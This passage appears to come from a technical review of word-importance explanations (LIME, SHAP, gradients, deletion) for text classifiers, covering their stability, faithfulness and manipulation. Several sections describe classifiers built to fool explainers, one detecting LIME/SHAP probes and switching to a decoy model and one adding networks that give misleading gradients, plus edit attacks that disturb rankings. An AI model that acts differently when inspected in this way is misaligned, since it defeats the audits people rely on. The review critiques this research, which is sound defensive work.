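LIME removes words at random, so two runs on the same text and classifier can rank the words differently. Gradient and deletion rankings have no random step and are normally the same every time. But a slight edit to the text can change any ranking, and a developer can design a classifier to make the ranking misleading.

On long film reviews, about four of LIME's top five words stay the same from run to run. Small edits chosen to disturb the ranking reduce that to between three and four. A classifier built to mislead LIME can completely hide the classifier's most important feature, though the experiment used tables of personal data, not text. The text classifiers in this section are CNNs, LSTMs and BERT-type models from 2019 or earlier.

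### Rerunning LIME on an unchanged text

Burger and colleagues ran LIME with between 1,000 and 7,000 samples per text and compared each result with a run at the default 5,000. They used BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT classifiers on IMDB reviews, descriptions of medical symptoms, and short sentences labelled for gender bias.

| Texts | Average length in words | Mean similarity to the 5,000-sample run (%) | Lowest similarity (%) |
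|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | 11 | 82.0 | 75.5 |
| Symptoms | 29 | 84.0 | 72.9 |
| IMDB | 230 | 71.5 | 67.3 |

The rankings became more alike as the number of samples grew, though each increase helped less. On IMDB, with fewer than about 4,000 samples, small changes in the number of samples altered the ranking a lot. Burger and colleagues criticise earlier work for using 500 samples, which they say makes LIME look much less stable than it is. The BeamAttack trials also used 500, even on long news articles.

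This experiment doesn't compare two runs with the same settings, and the paper doesn't give the number of texts or the similarity measure. A later baseline in the same paper is easier to interpret. It measures how much the explanation of an unedited text changes because of random sampling alone, with about 4,500 samples for an IMDB review. On average across the three classifiers, 83% of the top five words stayed in the top five.

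The order within the top five was less stable. Its rank correlation averaged about 0.55, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. LIME therefore identifies a group of important words more reliably than it identifies the most important one.

A tester can make LIME give the same ranking on every run by fixing the seed of its random number generator. This hides the sampling error without reducing it, because a different seed would still give a different ranking.

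### What the coefficients converge to

With enough samples, LIME's random error disappears. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the coefficients approach fixed values, which depend only on the classifier, the text and LIME's settings. For word $j$ in a text with $d$ distinct words, the limit is

$$\beta_j = \frac{1}{c_d}\Big(\sigma_1\,\mathbb{E}[\pi f] + \sigma_2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi z_j f] + \sigma_3 \sum_{k\neq j}\mathbb{E}[\pi z_k f]\Big)$$

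As before, $f$ is the classifier's output, $\pi$ is the sample's weight and $z_j$ is the mask entry for word $j$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible samples. The constants $c_d$, $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_3$ depend only on $d$ and the kernel width. With a very wide kernel, the formula roughly reduces to the comparison of average outputs described in the first section.

The limit is linear in $f$. If a classifier's output is the sum of two functions, each of its coefficients is the sum of the corresponding coefficients for those functions. Doubling every output doubles every coefficient, and adding the same constant to every output changes only the intercept.

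The proof also gives a number of samples that is enough to get close to the limit with high probability. Its main term grows in proportion to

$$d^{\,9}\,e^{10/\nu^2}$$

so doubling the number of distinct words multiplies it by 512. At the default kernel width of $\nu = 0.25$, the exponential alone is more than $10^{69}$. Mardaoui and Garreau acknowledge that the number becomes unreasonably large for long texts and narrow kernels. It is a worst-case guarantee, and LIME often needs far fewer samples. When they ran LIME 100 times with its default 5,000 samples on a linear model and a text of 29 distinct words, the coefficients matched the theory very well.

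Drawing more samples can't show which kernel width to use. Two testers using different widths could each get a ranking that stays the same on every run but differs from the other's.

### Why long texts need more samples

A simplified version of LIME shows why length matters. Suppose each sample keeps each word with probability one half, all samples have equal weight, and there are many more samples than words. The typical random error in a coefficient is then about

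$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{2s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of samples and $s$ is the standard deviation of the part of the output that the linear model can't explain. With $s = 0.2$, the error is about 0.006 for 5,000 samples and 0.018 for 500.

If the true coefficients of "dull" and "slow" are 0.10 and 0.08, LIME puts the two words in the wrong order in fewer than 1% of runs with 5,000 samples, but in about 21% with 500. If the coefficients differ by only 0.005, the order is wrong in 27% of runs with 5,000 samples and 42% with 500.

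In a long text, many words usually share the influence on the output, so the differences between their coefficients are smaller. If every difference is half as large, LIME needs four times as many samples to order the words equally well. The gap between the top few words and the rest is often larger, which would explain why the top few are more stable than the ranking as a whole.

The error is larger still when the number of samples is close to the number of words. Tang and colleagues simulated LIME's regression with 200 samples and calculated its condition number, which measures how much the regression can magnify errors in its data. The condition number was always below 7 for texts of 20 words and mostly below 13 for texts of 20 to 40 words, and they count anything under 30 as stable. LimeAttack uses about one sample per word, which is far outside the range these experiments covered.

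### Editing the text but keeping the prediction

Burger and colleagues built an attack called XAIFooler, which tries to change LIME's ranking without changing the classifier's prediction. It replaces words with synonyms, except for stop words and the top-ranked words. For each word, it looks for a replacement that makes the new ranking less similar to the original, measured by rank-biased overlap. The edited text must also stay close to the original in meaning. The paper's main text limits edits to 10% of the words, with at least three allowed in short texts, but an appendix gives the limit as 20%.

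In one example, the classifier predicts peptic ulcers from a patient's description of a rash and joint pain. XAIFooler changes "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The prediction stays the same, but "joint" falls from third place to eleventh.

The table shows the percentage of the original top words that stayed at the top, averaged over the three classifiers. "Random edits" means that both the word and its replacement were chosen at random.

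| Texts | Top words counted | No edits | Random edits | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 5 | 83 | 81 | 73 |
| Symptoms | 3 | 83 | 81 | 71 |
| Gender bias | 2 | 90 | 75 | 73 |

On IMDB, XAIFooler pushes an average of 1.4 words out of LIME's top five, but LIME's randomness alone pushes out 0.9, and random edits add almost nothing to that 0.9. On the gender bias sentences, random edits change the ranking nearly as much as XAIFooler does, probably because three edits change more than a quarter of the words in an eleven-word sentence.

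XAIFooler has a larger effect on how far the top words move. Burger and colleagues measure this by the absolute change in rank. On IMDB, the change averaged 5.5 without edits, 6.7 with random edits and 11.5 with XAIFooler.

Some of XAIFooler's advantage may come from LIME's randomness rather than the edits. The attack runs LIME on many candidate texts and keeps those with the most unusual rankings, so it may select texts for which LIME happened to draw unusual samples. The printed algorithm returns the ranking from this search. If the results use that ranking instead of a fresh one, they overstate the effect of the edits. A fairer baseline would run LIME on the unedited text equally often and keep the most unusual result.

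### Gradients and attention under small edits

Gradients involve no random step, but edits to the text can still change the rankings they give. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) introduced TextExplanationFooler in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*. The method works much like XAIFooler but targets plain gradients, integrated gradients and attention weights. They didn't test it on LIME or SHAP.

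The attack first masks each word separately to see which ones change the explanation most. Starting with those, it tries 15 synonyms for each word and keeps the one that moves the attributions furthest from the original without changing the label. Ivankay and colleagues tested it on six types of classifier and five datasets, including AG News, IMDB and MR. In every case, it lowered the correlation between the old and new attributions more than random synonyms did. In two examples, the correlation fell below 0.2 while the classifier's confidence stayed at 0.97 or higher.

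They also tested word choice and synonym choice separately. Choosing the words at random but the synonyms carefully worked almost as well as the full attack, while the reverse worked only slightly better than choosing both at random. PWWS showed the same pattern in attacks on predictions.

This attack is less restricted than XAIFooler because it can replace the most important words. If it replaces "good" with a rarer synonym, the classifier may rely less on the new word, and a faithful ranking should then change. Some edits also change the meaning of the text. One news item about Donald Rumsfeld becomes an item about Clinton, and the most common replacement for "great" in IMDB reviews is "whopping". The results therefore show that rankings can change a lot while the label stays the same, but not that the new rankings are wrong.

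Ivankay and colleagues edited texts to change the attributions that one method gave for one classifier. The edited texts also changed the attributions from other classifiers and methods, by more than random edits did but by much less than edits aimed at those classifiers and methods.

### Is the explainer or the classifier at fault?

When an edit changes a ranking, the explanation method may be unstable, or the classifier may have started to rely on different words. Tang and colleagues tried to separate these two causes by adding random noise either to the word embeddings, which affects the classifier, or to the output probabilities, which affects only the explanation method. They then compared the rankings with and without the noise for LIME, Kernel SHAP and a version of SHAP that samples word orders.

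Tang and colleagues tested a CNN, an LSTM and BERT on four datasets. Noise in the embeddings lowered both the rank correlation and the overlap of the top five words. Noise in the output probabilities had no visible effect on either, even at the highest noise level. They conclude that the classifier is the more likely source of unstable explanations.

Surprisingly, output noise had no effect. The strongest noise had a variance of 1, although probabilities only range from 0 to 1, and LIME had just 200 samples to average it out. If each sample had received its own noise, the error per coefficient would have been about 0.14 by the simplified formula above, enough to scramble the word ranking in most texts.

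One possible explanation is that each text received a single draw of noise, shared by all of its samples. This fits the printed formula, where the noise has an index for the class but none for the sample. Shared noise would add the same constant to every sample's probability for a class and then divide the results by the same number. Because LIME is linear in the output, this would multiply every coefficient by the same factor and leave the ranking of words by coefficient size unchanged. The test would therefore not measure whether LIME is stable.

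The test also doesn't measure the instability that Burger and colleagues found on unedited texts. The classifier is fixed in that case, so the differences must come from LIME's sampling. When the text changes, the sampling and the edit probably both contribute, but neither paper shows how much each does. To separate them, a tester could run LIME several times on each version of a text and check whether the rankings differ more between versions than between runs on the same version.

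### Classifiers that behave differently when explained

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, considered a developer who wants to hide what a classifier relies on. LIME and SHAP learn about a classifier from artificial inputs, which often look unlike real ones. The developer can therefore train a detector to recognise artificial inputs and combine two classifiers:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real} \\ \psi(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks artificial} \end{cases}$$

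Real cases go to $f$, which discriminates, while the artificial inputs go to $\psi$, which uses a harmless decoy feature. The explanation then mostly describes $\psi$.

Slack and colleagues built classifiers whose real decisions depended only on race or gender. They used records of criminal defendants (COMPAS), crime statistics for US communities, and German credit applications. The first two columns show how often the attack moved the top rank from race or gender to the decoy. The last column shows how often the classifier built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the discriminatory one on new cases. All figures are in per cent.

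| Data | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Same decision, SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100 | 84 | 91 |
| Communities | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| German credit | 91 | 85 | 80 |

The classifiers built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the discriminating ones in every case. SHAP was harder to fool, particularly when $\psi$ used two decoy features. The success rate then fell to 67% on COMPAS and 71% on the community data. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's adding-up property, which tends to spread the credit over several features. Changing LIME's kernel width did not affect the attack.

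They didn't test the idea on text, but it could work there too. LIME's samples are missing so many words that a detector might easily tell them from normal writing. Deletion removes only one word, which should be harder to spot. A text attack that replaces words with synonyms also sends the classifier fairly natural sentences, which would mostly go to $f$. A misleading ranking could make the attack start with the wrong words, but it wouldn't hide a label change.

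### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS experiment. LIME resisted the attack until the detector was fairly accurate and then failed abruptly, whereas SHAP started to fail earlier but more gradually. They proposed a defence, also called SHLIME, that multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value.

They report that SHLIME stayed accurate until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75 and then declined gradually. In their replication, LIME began to fail sharply at about the same point, so SHLIME's advantage is mainly its slower decline.

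Chauhan and colleagues tested SHLIME only against detectors built for LIME or SHAP, and acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair without a detector built for SHLIME. They also haven't checked how well SHLIME explains ordinary classifiers.

Multiplying LIME and SHAP values also causes problems. If an attack reduces a feature's LIME value to zero, the product is zero however large its SHAP value is. Two negative values give a positive product, so a word that both methods count against a class would appear to support it. SHAP values can be negative, although Chauhan and colleagues say they lie between 0 and 1. SHLIME also needs the samples of both methods.

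### Misleading gradients

A developer can also mislead a tester who has the weights. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, 2020) added a second, smaller network to a trained classifier. The small network gives almost the same score to every class, so it hardly affects the prediction, but it has very steep gradients for words the developer chooses.

A function whose value barely changes can still have steep slopes. For example, $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ stays within 0.001 of zero, but its slope reaches 10. A gradient measures only the slope, so adding such a function to a classifier can hide the classifier's own gradients.

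Wang and colleagues tested this on BERT with SST-2 film reviews and made the gradients point to stop words. In a second version, they also retrained the original classifier to have small gradients of its own. The table shows how often a stop word ranked first, in per cent:

| Ranking | Original classifier | With the second network | With small original gradients too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 13.9 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
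| SmoothGrad | 12.5 | 95.5 | 96.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.0 | 10.0 | 46.7 |

Accuracy fell from 92.7% to 92.2% in the first version and stayed at 92.7% in the second. Many attacks skip stop words and would ignore this decoy, but a developer could choose a decoy that isn't a stop word.

In another test, the second network made the gradients point to the first word of each text. The gradient attack HotFlip then usually wasted its first edit. It needed two edits to change the label of about as many reviews as it had previously changed with one (31.7%).

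The first version failed completely against integrated gradients. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that two classifiers with identical outputs must have identical integrated gradients, but the same is true of plain gradients. A likelier reason is that integrated gradients add up the slopes along a path, so the rises and falls of a ripple mostly cancel out.

Wang and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP should also be unaffected, because they use only the classifier's outputs. They recommend using several kinds of explanation, since it isn't clear whether one classifier could make all of them misleading.

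### How much of the ranking has to be stable

An attack on a text classifier usually changes only a few words, so the lower part of the ranking often doesn't matter. The LIME attack by Gao and colleagues changed about six words in an average IMDB review. If four of LIME's top five words stay the same from run to run, such an attack will usually begin with mostly the same words. The order within the top five matters more when the attack can change only one word, as is the case for LimeAttack on an average MR review.

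A tester can check stability without extra calls to the classifier by splitting 5,000 LIME samples into two halves, fitting a linear model to each, and comparing the top five words. If the two lists have few words in common, the tester needs more samples for that text or a simpler ranking method. If they mostly agree, the tester can fit the final model to all 5,000 samples, which should give a more stable ranking than either half. Agreement doesn't show that the ranking is faithful, since sorting the words alphabetically would also give the same list both times.

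## Whether the top-ranked words are the ones the classifier relies on

To check whether a ranking is faithful, researchers remove the top-ranked words and see how the classifier's output changes. They also train classifiers to follow a rule they have chosen, so that they know which words matter.

Gradients, LIME and SHAP have each come out ahead in at least one of these comparisons. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how the researchers set up each method, and some from tests that favour rankings computed in the same way as the test. Most of the classifiers are CNNs, LSTMs and BERT-type models. The only experiment here with large language models as classifiers uses two from 2024 and doesn't run LIME or SHAP.

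### Removing the top words or keeping only them

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the probability of the predicted class when the tester removes the top $k$ words. Sufficiency is the fall when the tester removes everything else:

$$\text{Comp}_k = f(x) - f(x \text{ without the top } k) \qquad \text{Suff}_k = f(x) - f(\text{only the top } k)$$

A good ranking scores high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits DeYoung and colleagues (2020) with making these two tests standard.

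The classifier gives the full three-word review from the first section a probability of 0.95. Deletion ranks "slow" first and ties "dull" and "boring", so this example assumes the tester puts "dull" second. Shapley values rank "dull" and "boring" above "slow".

| Ranking | Top words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, $k=1$ | "slow" | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Shapley, $k=1$ | "dull" | 0 | 0.05 |
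| Deletion, $k=2$ | "slow", "dull" | 0.05 | 0 |
| Shapley, $k=2$ | "dull", "boring" | 0.40 | 0.05 |

With one word, the deletion ranking scores better on comprehensiveness and the Shapley ranking scores better on sufficiency. With two words, the results are reversed. Averaged over both values of $k$, the Shapley ranking scores better on both tests, with 0.20 against 0.05 for comprehensiveness (higher is better) and 0.05 against 0.20 for sufficiency (lower is better). Because the choice of $k$ can change which ranking scores better, researchers usually average over several values.

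Both tests also work when the classifier returns only a label. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often the label changes after removing the top words, and how often it stays the same after keeping only those words. It removes the same number of tokens for every method it compares and adds a baseline that removes random tokens.

### Tests that favour one kind of ranking

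No ranking can score higher than a deletion ranking on comprehensiveness at $k=1$. The deletion ranking's first word is by definition the one whose removal lowers the probability most, so the test only repeats the calculation that produced the ranking.

Infidelity, another common measure, has a similar problem. The tester alters the input at random many times, uses the attributions to predict how much the output will change each time, and averages the squared errors. Yang and colleagues prove that their method, MASE, has the lowest possible infidelity. But MASE fits a linear function to random changes by least squares, so it must have the smallest squared error on changes of that kind. If the tester removed random words instead, LIME would have the lowest infidelity for the same reason, apart from the effect of its weights and penalty.

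A third check is whether the attributions add up to the change in output between a baseline and the full text. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out, methods with the completeness property pass it by definition. A method that gave every word an equal share of the total would also pass, even though it wouldn't rank the words.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness as separate criteria that can rank explanations differently. Anyone who claims that one method is more faithful than another therefore needs to say which criterion they used.

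### Gradients ahead of LIME and Shapley values

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared gradients, deletion, LIME and sampled Shapley values on a CNN, an LSTM and BERT. They used long film reviews, tweets and sentence pairs from SNLI. They masked the top 10% of the tokens in each ranking, then the top 20%, and so on up to 100%, and plotted the classifier's F1 score at each step. A smaller area under this curve indicates a better ranking, because it means the classifier got worse sooner.

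These are the areas for BERT, averaged over five training runs. "Deletion" replaces each token's embedding with zeros, and "summed" means that gradient times input keeps its sign, as in the first section:

| Ranking | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Deletion | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |
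| Gradient norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Gradient times input, summed | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| Gradient times input, norm | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |

The gradient norm beat LIME, deletion and Shapley values here, and also on the CNN and the LSTM. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradients are the most faithful of the methods. But how a gradient was turned into one number per word mattered more than whether the method used gradients. With BERT, summed gradient times input did no better than random order on the two sets of short texts.

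The results on film reviews are harder to explain. No ranking beat random order by more than 0.2 points, and LIME, deletion and Shapley values did 10 to 20 points worse. A noisy ranking should do about as well as random order. To do much worse, it has to systematically put unimportant words first. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the length of the reviews is the cause, but length alone would be more likely to make a ranking noisy than systematically wrong. The result also conflicts with the attacks on BERT described earlier, where deletion rankings flipped more labels than random order on long reviews.

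The two kinds of experiment test different parts of the ranking. The masking experiments hide a text in steps of a tenth. BERT reads at most 512 tokens, so on a long review the smallest step masks about fifty of them. The LIME attack by Gao and colleagues changed about six words per review, so the masking experiments give little evidence about whether the first six words are the ones the classifier relies on.

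LIME may also have had too few samples. On tweets with BERT, it used 48 times as much computation as deletion and clearly beat random order. In the other five combinations of short texts and classifiers, it used between 0.3 and 1.4 times as much computation as deletion, which allows very few samples. Its areas there were between 48 and 66. The Shapley result on sentence pairs is also doubtful, because its mean and spread exactly match those of random order, which looks like a copying error.

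Shapley values did better at another task, in which Atanasova and colleagues tried to predict the classifier's confidence from the attributions alone. For BERT on sentence pairs, with the confidence levels balanced, the average error was 0.16 with Shapley values and 0.26 with the gradient norm. Shapley values add up to the output by design, so their sizes can track the confidence even when their order is a poor guide to which words to mask.

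### LIME ahead of integrated gradients

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) found a different order. They allowed each method at most about 1,000 passes through a BERT classifier per text and tested it on 500 texts from each dataset. They removed or kept between 5% and 50% of the words and averaged the results. SNLI contains sentence pairs, and the other four datasets pair a question or claim with a document.

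They also tried searching for a set of words directly. Their local search starts from random sets, changes them slightly, and keeps each change that improves the score. The table gives the fall in probability in percentage points, where "IG" is integrated gradients:

| Dataset | Comp., IG | Comp., LIME | Comp., search | Suff., IG | Suff., LIME | Suff., search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.0 | 82.2 | 88.0 | 43.8 | 20.0 | −1.7 |
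| BoolQ | 16.8 | 52.0 | 72.8 | 20.8 | 2.2 | −1.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 26.5 | 47.6 | 56.3 | 1.2 | −16.1 | −20.8 |
| FEVER | 17.8 | 33.9 | 37.7 | 9.7 | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| MultiRC | 15.5 | 39.8 | 40.0 | 13.2 | −5.2 | −10.2 |

A negative sufficiency score means that the classifier was more confident with most of the text missing.

LIME beat integrated gradients in all ten comparisons, often by a wide margin. Plain gradients did much worse than the other methods. Hase and colleagues summed each word's gradient and kept the sign. They didn't test the gradient norm, which had done well in Atanasova and colleagues' tests a year earlier, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to.

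LIME also had an advantage in this test because it learned from texts with some words hidden in the same way the test hid them. Both used the attention mask, which stops a transformer from using the hidden words. Integrated gradients made most of its calculations on blends of the text's embeddings with those of a row of mask tokens, and the test never used such blends.

The direct search beat LIME in every comparison, by up to 20.8 points on comprehensiveness. Even keeping the best of about 1,000 random sets beat LIME on sufficiency on all five datasets in the table. This is partly because the search optimises the same score used to evaluate it. But a tester who wants a few words that jointly lower the probability has the same aim, and could use 1,000 calls to try sets of words instead of fitting a linear model. The search doesn't rank the words it returns, though, and removing them isn't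 the same as replacing them with synonyms.

### Texts with missing words look unnatural

All these tests give the classifier texts unlike those it was trained on. The usual objection, which the first section described for images, is that the score could fall because information was lost or because the input is unusual. Hase and colleagues think this objection is too weak. They argue that, for a particular trained classifier, removing the words is undoubtedly what lowered the probability.

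Another reason they object is that a classifier trained without mask tokens hasn't learned how to respond to them, so its response depends on its design and its random starting values. People expect an attribution to reflect what the classifier learned from data, but this one partly reflects those other factors.

Their example is a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word leaves just the mask token, so every attribution depends on the classifier's output for that token. Suppose the classifier gives "good" a probability of 0.95 and the mask token 0.50. The attribution of "good" is then 0.45. A second classifier, trained on the same data from a different random start, might also give "good" 0.95 but give the mask token 0.90, and the attribution would be 0.05.

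Choosing a better way to remove words helps somewhat. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens from SNLI pairs and film reviews in five ways and measured how accurate BERT and RoBERTa remained. Accuracy stayed highest when they replaced the tokens with mask tokens or hid them with the attention mask. Setting the embeddings to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than using mask tokens, and deleting the tokens lowered it by up to 5 points more than using the attention mask. Filling the gaps with a language model's guesses was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

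That last result may be misleading, because Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a sign of how natural the altered text looks to the classifier. The classifier may change its answer even when the text is natural, for example if the language model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "great".

Their stronger remedy is to train the classifier on texts with missing words. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps the original label but has 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. This lowered ordinary test accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

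The faithfulness scores also changed a lot. With the best of the random sets, comprehensiveness on BoolQ fell from 55.8 to 31.6, so much of the original score came from the classifier's reaction to incomplete texts. LIME still beat integrated gradients on every dataset and both tests, which makes its advantage more convincing.

A tester can't retrain a closed classifier, and a developer who does would have a new classifier to explain. Testers without the weights can still choose how to remove words, but they can't set the attention mask through an ordinary API.

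A simpler adjustment is to rescale the scores. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides the fall in probability by the original probability. A fall from 0.95 to 0.55 then counts as 42%, and a fall from 0.60 to 0.20 as 67%, though both are falls of 0.40. On any one text, this divides every method's score by the same number, so it can't change which ranking scores highest. It only changes how much each text counts towards the average, and it doesn't solve the problem of unnatural inputs.

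### Planting a shortcut in the training data

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) train the classifier on a rule they chose, so they know which words should rank first. This lets them score a ranking without removing words.

They take a dataset and add 20% more texts, each a copy of an existing text with special tokens inserted. The tokens determine the label, whatever the rest of the text says. There are three kinds of rule:

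- A single token decides. "#0" means class 0 and "#1" means class 1.
- A token decides only if another special token is also in the text.
- The order of two tokens decides. "#0" before "#1" means class 0, and the reverse means class 1.

They then check that the classifier learned the rule. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, every new BERT and LSTM classifier was at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data were 50% accurate, the same as guessing. On ordinary texts, the new classifiers lost at most 0.6 points on average. Nothing else in the test texts predicted the label, so the new classifiers must have used the special tokens.

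Bastings and colleagues score each ranking in two ways. Precision is the share of the top $k$ places that the shortcut tokens fill, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the shortcut. Mean rank is how far down the list a reader has to go to find all the shortcut tokens. If the two tokens of a shortcut rank 1st and 7th, precision is 50% and the rank is 7.

They compared plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME on film reviews and toxic comments, with up to eight versions of each gradient method. Some of the most popular versions did badly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had judged too simple worked very well on BERT. Small choices could matter a lot, such as taking the gradient of the logit instead of the probability, or changing the baseline for integrated gradients.

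The methods can differ widely on the same word. In one example, a film review, the gradient norm gave the token "eastwood" the highest score, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in between. This may be partly because the norm has no sign, so a word that opposes the prediction can rank first by the norm and last by a signed score. An attacker wants words that support the prediction, so the signed ranking is more useful if both are accurate.

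Two of the planted rules have tokens that matter only together, like "must" and "see" in the earlier example. None has tokens that can stand in for each other, like "dull" and "boring", although deletion and LIME differ most on such tokens. Bastings and colleagues also didn't test deletion or SHAP.

### MASE

Yang and colleagues ran a newer comparison in December 2025, on an LSTM and on BERT. They used IMDB reviews and Reuters news items with 46 possible topics. The table shows their delta accuracy (the share of texts the classifier gets wrong after masking) for five masked words, in per cent:

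| Ranking | LSTM, IMDB | LSTM, Reuters | BERT, IMDB | BERT, Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.3 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| LIME | 11.3 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| SHAP | 66.3 | 7.8 | 11.7 | 22.6 |
| Gradient norm | 16.3 | 19.8 | 9.7 | 6.7 |
| MASE | 64.6 | 48.1 | 21.6 | 25.6 |

MASE did best in three of the four cases and nearly as well as SHAP in the other. LIME did worse than the gradient norm in all four.

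LIME's results look too poor to trust. On IMDB with BERT, masking the word LIME ranked first changed 4.5% of the predictions, and masking its top fifteen changed only 6.2%. The other fourteen words added just 1.7 percentage points, while going from one random word to fifteen added 4.0. LIME is unlikely to find the most important word and then do worse than chance on the rest. One possible cause is ranking words by the size of their coefficients and ignoring the sign, which could put words that oppose the prediction near the top. Masking those words makes the classifier more confident in its prediction.

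The SHAP figures for BERT are also puzzling. Yang and colleagues say that they left SHAP out for BERT because Deep SHAP doesn't support the model, yet they report SHAP results for it without explaining how they computed them.

MASE is closely related to gradient times input. It multiplies each word's embedding by a random number $c_i$ close to 1 and fits a linear function to the changes in output. For very small changes, the slope for word $i$ is

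$$\left.\frac{\partial}{\partial c_i} f(c_1 e_1, \dots, c_n e_n)\right|_{c=1} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} e_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{ij}}$$

which is exactly gradient times input. With larger changes, MASE estimates an average of this quantity over nearby embeddings, apart from a step that first puts the embeddings on a common scale. A tester with the weights could compute nearly the same thing with a few backward passes. Yang and colleagues compare MASE with the gradient norm but not with gradient times input, so it isn't clear what the sampling adds.

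The comparison also doesn't include a deletion ranking. For a tester who can see only the classifier's scores, LIME is the relevant row of the table, since MASE requires the embeddings and Deep SHAP requires the weights.

### Words that people would pick

A ranking is plausible if its top words are the ones people would have chosen. Atanasova and colleagues also compared the rankings with human highlights, and found that high agreement with people didn't coincide with high faithfulness. The rankings were usually most faithful on the CNN, but agreed best with people on BERT when the classifier judged sentence pairs.

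A preprint from November 2026 shows how misleading agreement can be. Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026), in *Reading Why*, trained small transformers on SNLI pairs in which people had highlighted the words that decided the answer. Their main subject is a transformer designed to run on light and on quantum computers, but they also trained an ordinary one. For 1,000 test pairs, they measured how often deleting a ranking's first token changed the answer. They also measured what share of its top tokens people had highlighted. The figures are in per cent:

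| Ranking | Answer changed | Highlighted by people |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 55 | 50 |
| Attention times gradient | 40 | 55 |
| Integrated gradients | 31 | 47 |
| Gradient times input | 14 | 40 |
| Rarest word of the second sentence first | 21–24 | 58 |
| Last token first | 6–8 | 59 |
| Random | 5–6 | 35 |

Ranking the tokens from last to first matched people's judgments of word importance better than any ranking computed from a classifier. Yet deleting the last token changed the classifier's answer hardly more often than deleting a random one. A ranking can therefore look very sensible to a human reader and still be almost useless to an attacker.

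This result depends on how the sentence pairs are laid out. People mostly highlighted late, rare words in the second sentence. Each pair has about 23 tokens, a third of them highlighted, so ranking tokens from last to first mostly selects the second sentence. Even ranking that sentence's tokens in random order reached 50%. Last-to-first ranking wouldn't work on a film review, where the important words can be anywhere.

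The classifiers were also weak. The ordinary transformer was 77% accurate, no better than a simple model that ignores word order. Atanasova and colleagues found that BERT's rankings agreed with people more closely than those of smaller networks on this kind of text, so rankings from a stronger classifier might agree with people better than a ranking by word position does. The experiment is still good evidence that agreement with people should be measured against a baseline other than chance.

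The 55% for deletion is close to the maximum, because only about 55% of the answers can be changed by deleting a single token. Deletion scores this high because it tries every token, so its score doesn't show that it would find the right words under a different test. Tongloy and colleagues also report each result as a share of this maximum, which helps in comparing classifiers because some are easier to change than others. By this measure, integrated gradients reached 56% and gradient times input 26%.

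Deleting the five lowest-ranked tokens should change no answers, but it changed 10% of them with integrated gradients and 29% with gradient times input. Deleting five random tokens changed about 20%. Gradient times input did much better on the model that ignores word order, where deleting its top-ranked token changed 43% of the answers. A tester therefore shouldn't assume that a method's result on one architecture holds for another.

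### Large language models as classifiers

Running these methods on a large language model takes far more computation. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) estimate that LIME or SHAP needs 100 to 1,000 calls per text, which they call impractical. They didn't measure this, but the range fits the sample sizes in the earlier experiments. LIME's default of 5,000 is well above it. Deletion takes 19 calls for an 18-word review and about 214 for an average IMDB review.

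Asking the model which words mattered is much cheaper. Tan and colleagues tried three ways of doing it:

- Direct prompting asks for the label and the most important words in a single call.
- The parallel method asks the model to change the review as little as possible so that its sentiment flips. It checks that the label did change, then shows the model both versions and asks for the important words.
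- The sequential method starts with direct prompting, gets the edited review in the same way, then lets the model revise its list.

The second and third methods take four calls each. If the edit fails to change the label, they fall back on direct prompting. All three work without probabilities or weights.

To score a list, Tan and colleagues mask its words and ask the same model to fill the gaps so that the sentiment flips. They then check whether the model's label changes. They tested GPT-4o and LLaMA3-70B on 100 reviews from each of three datasets. For GPT-4o, the shares of changed labels were, in per cent:

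| Method | SST-2, one word | SST-2, three words | IMDB, three words | IMDB, five words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 62 | 81 | 44 | 68 |
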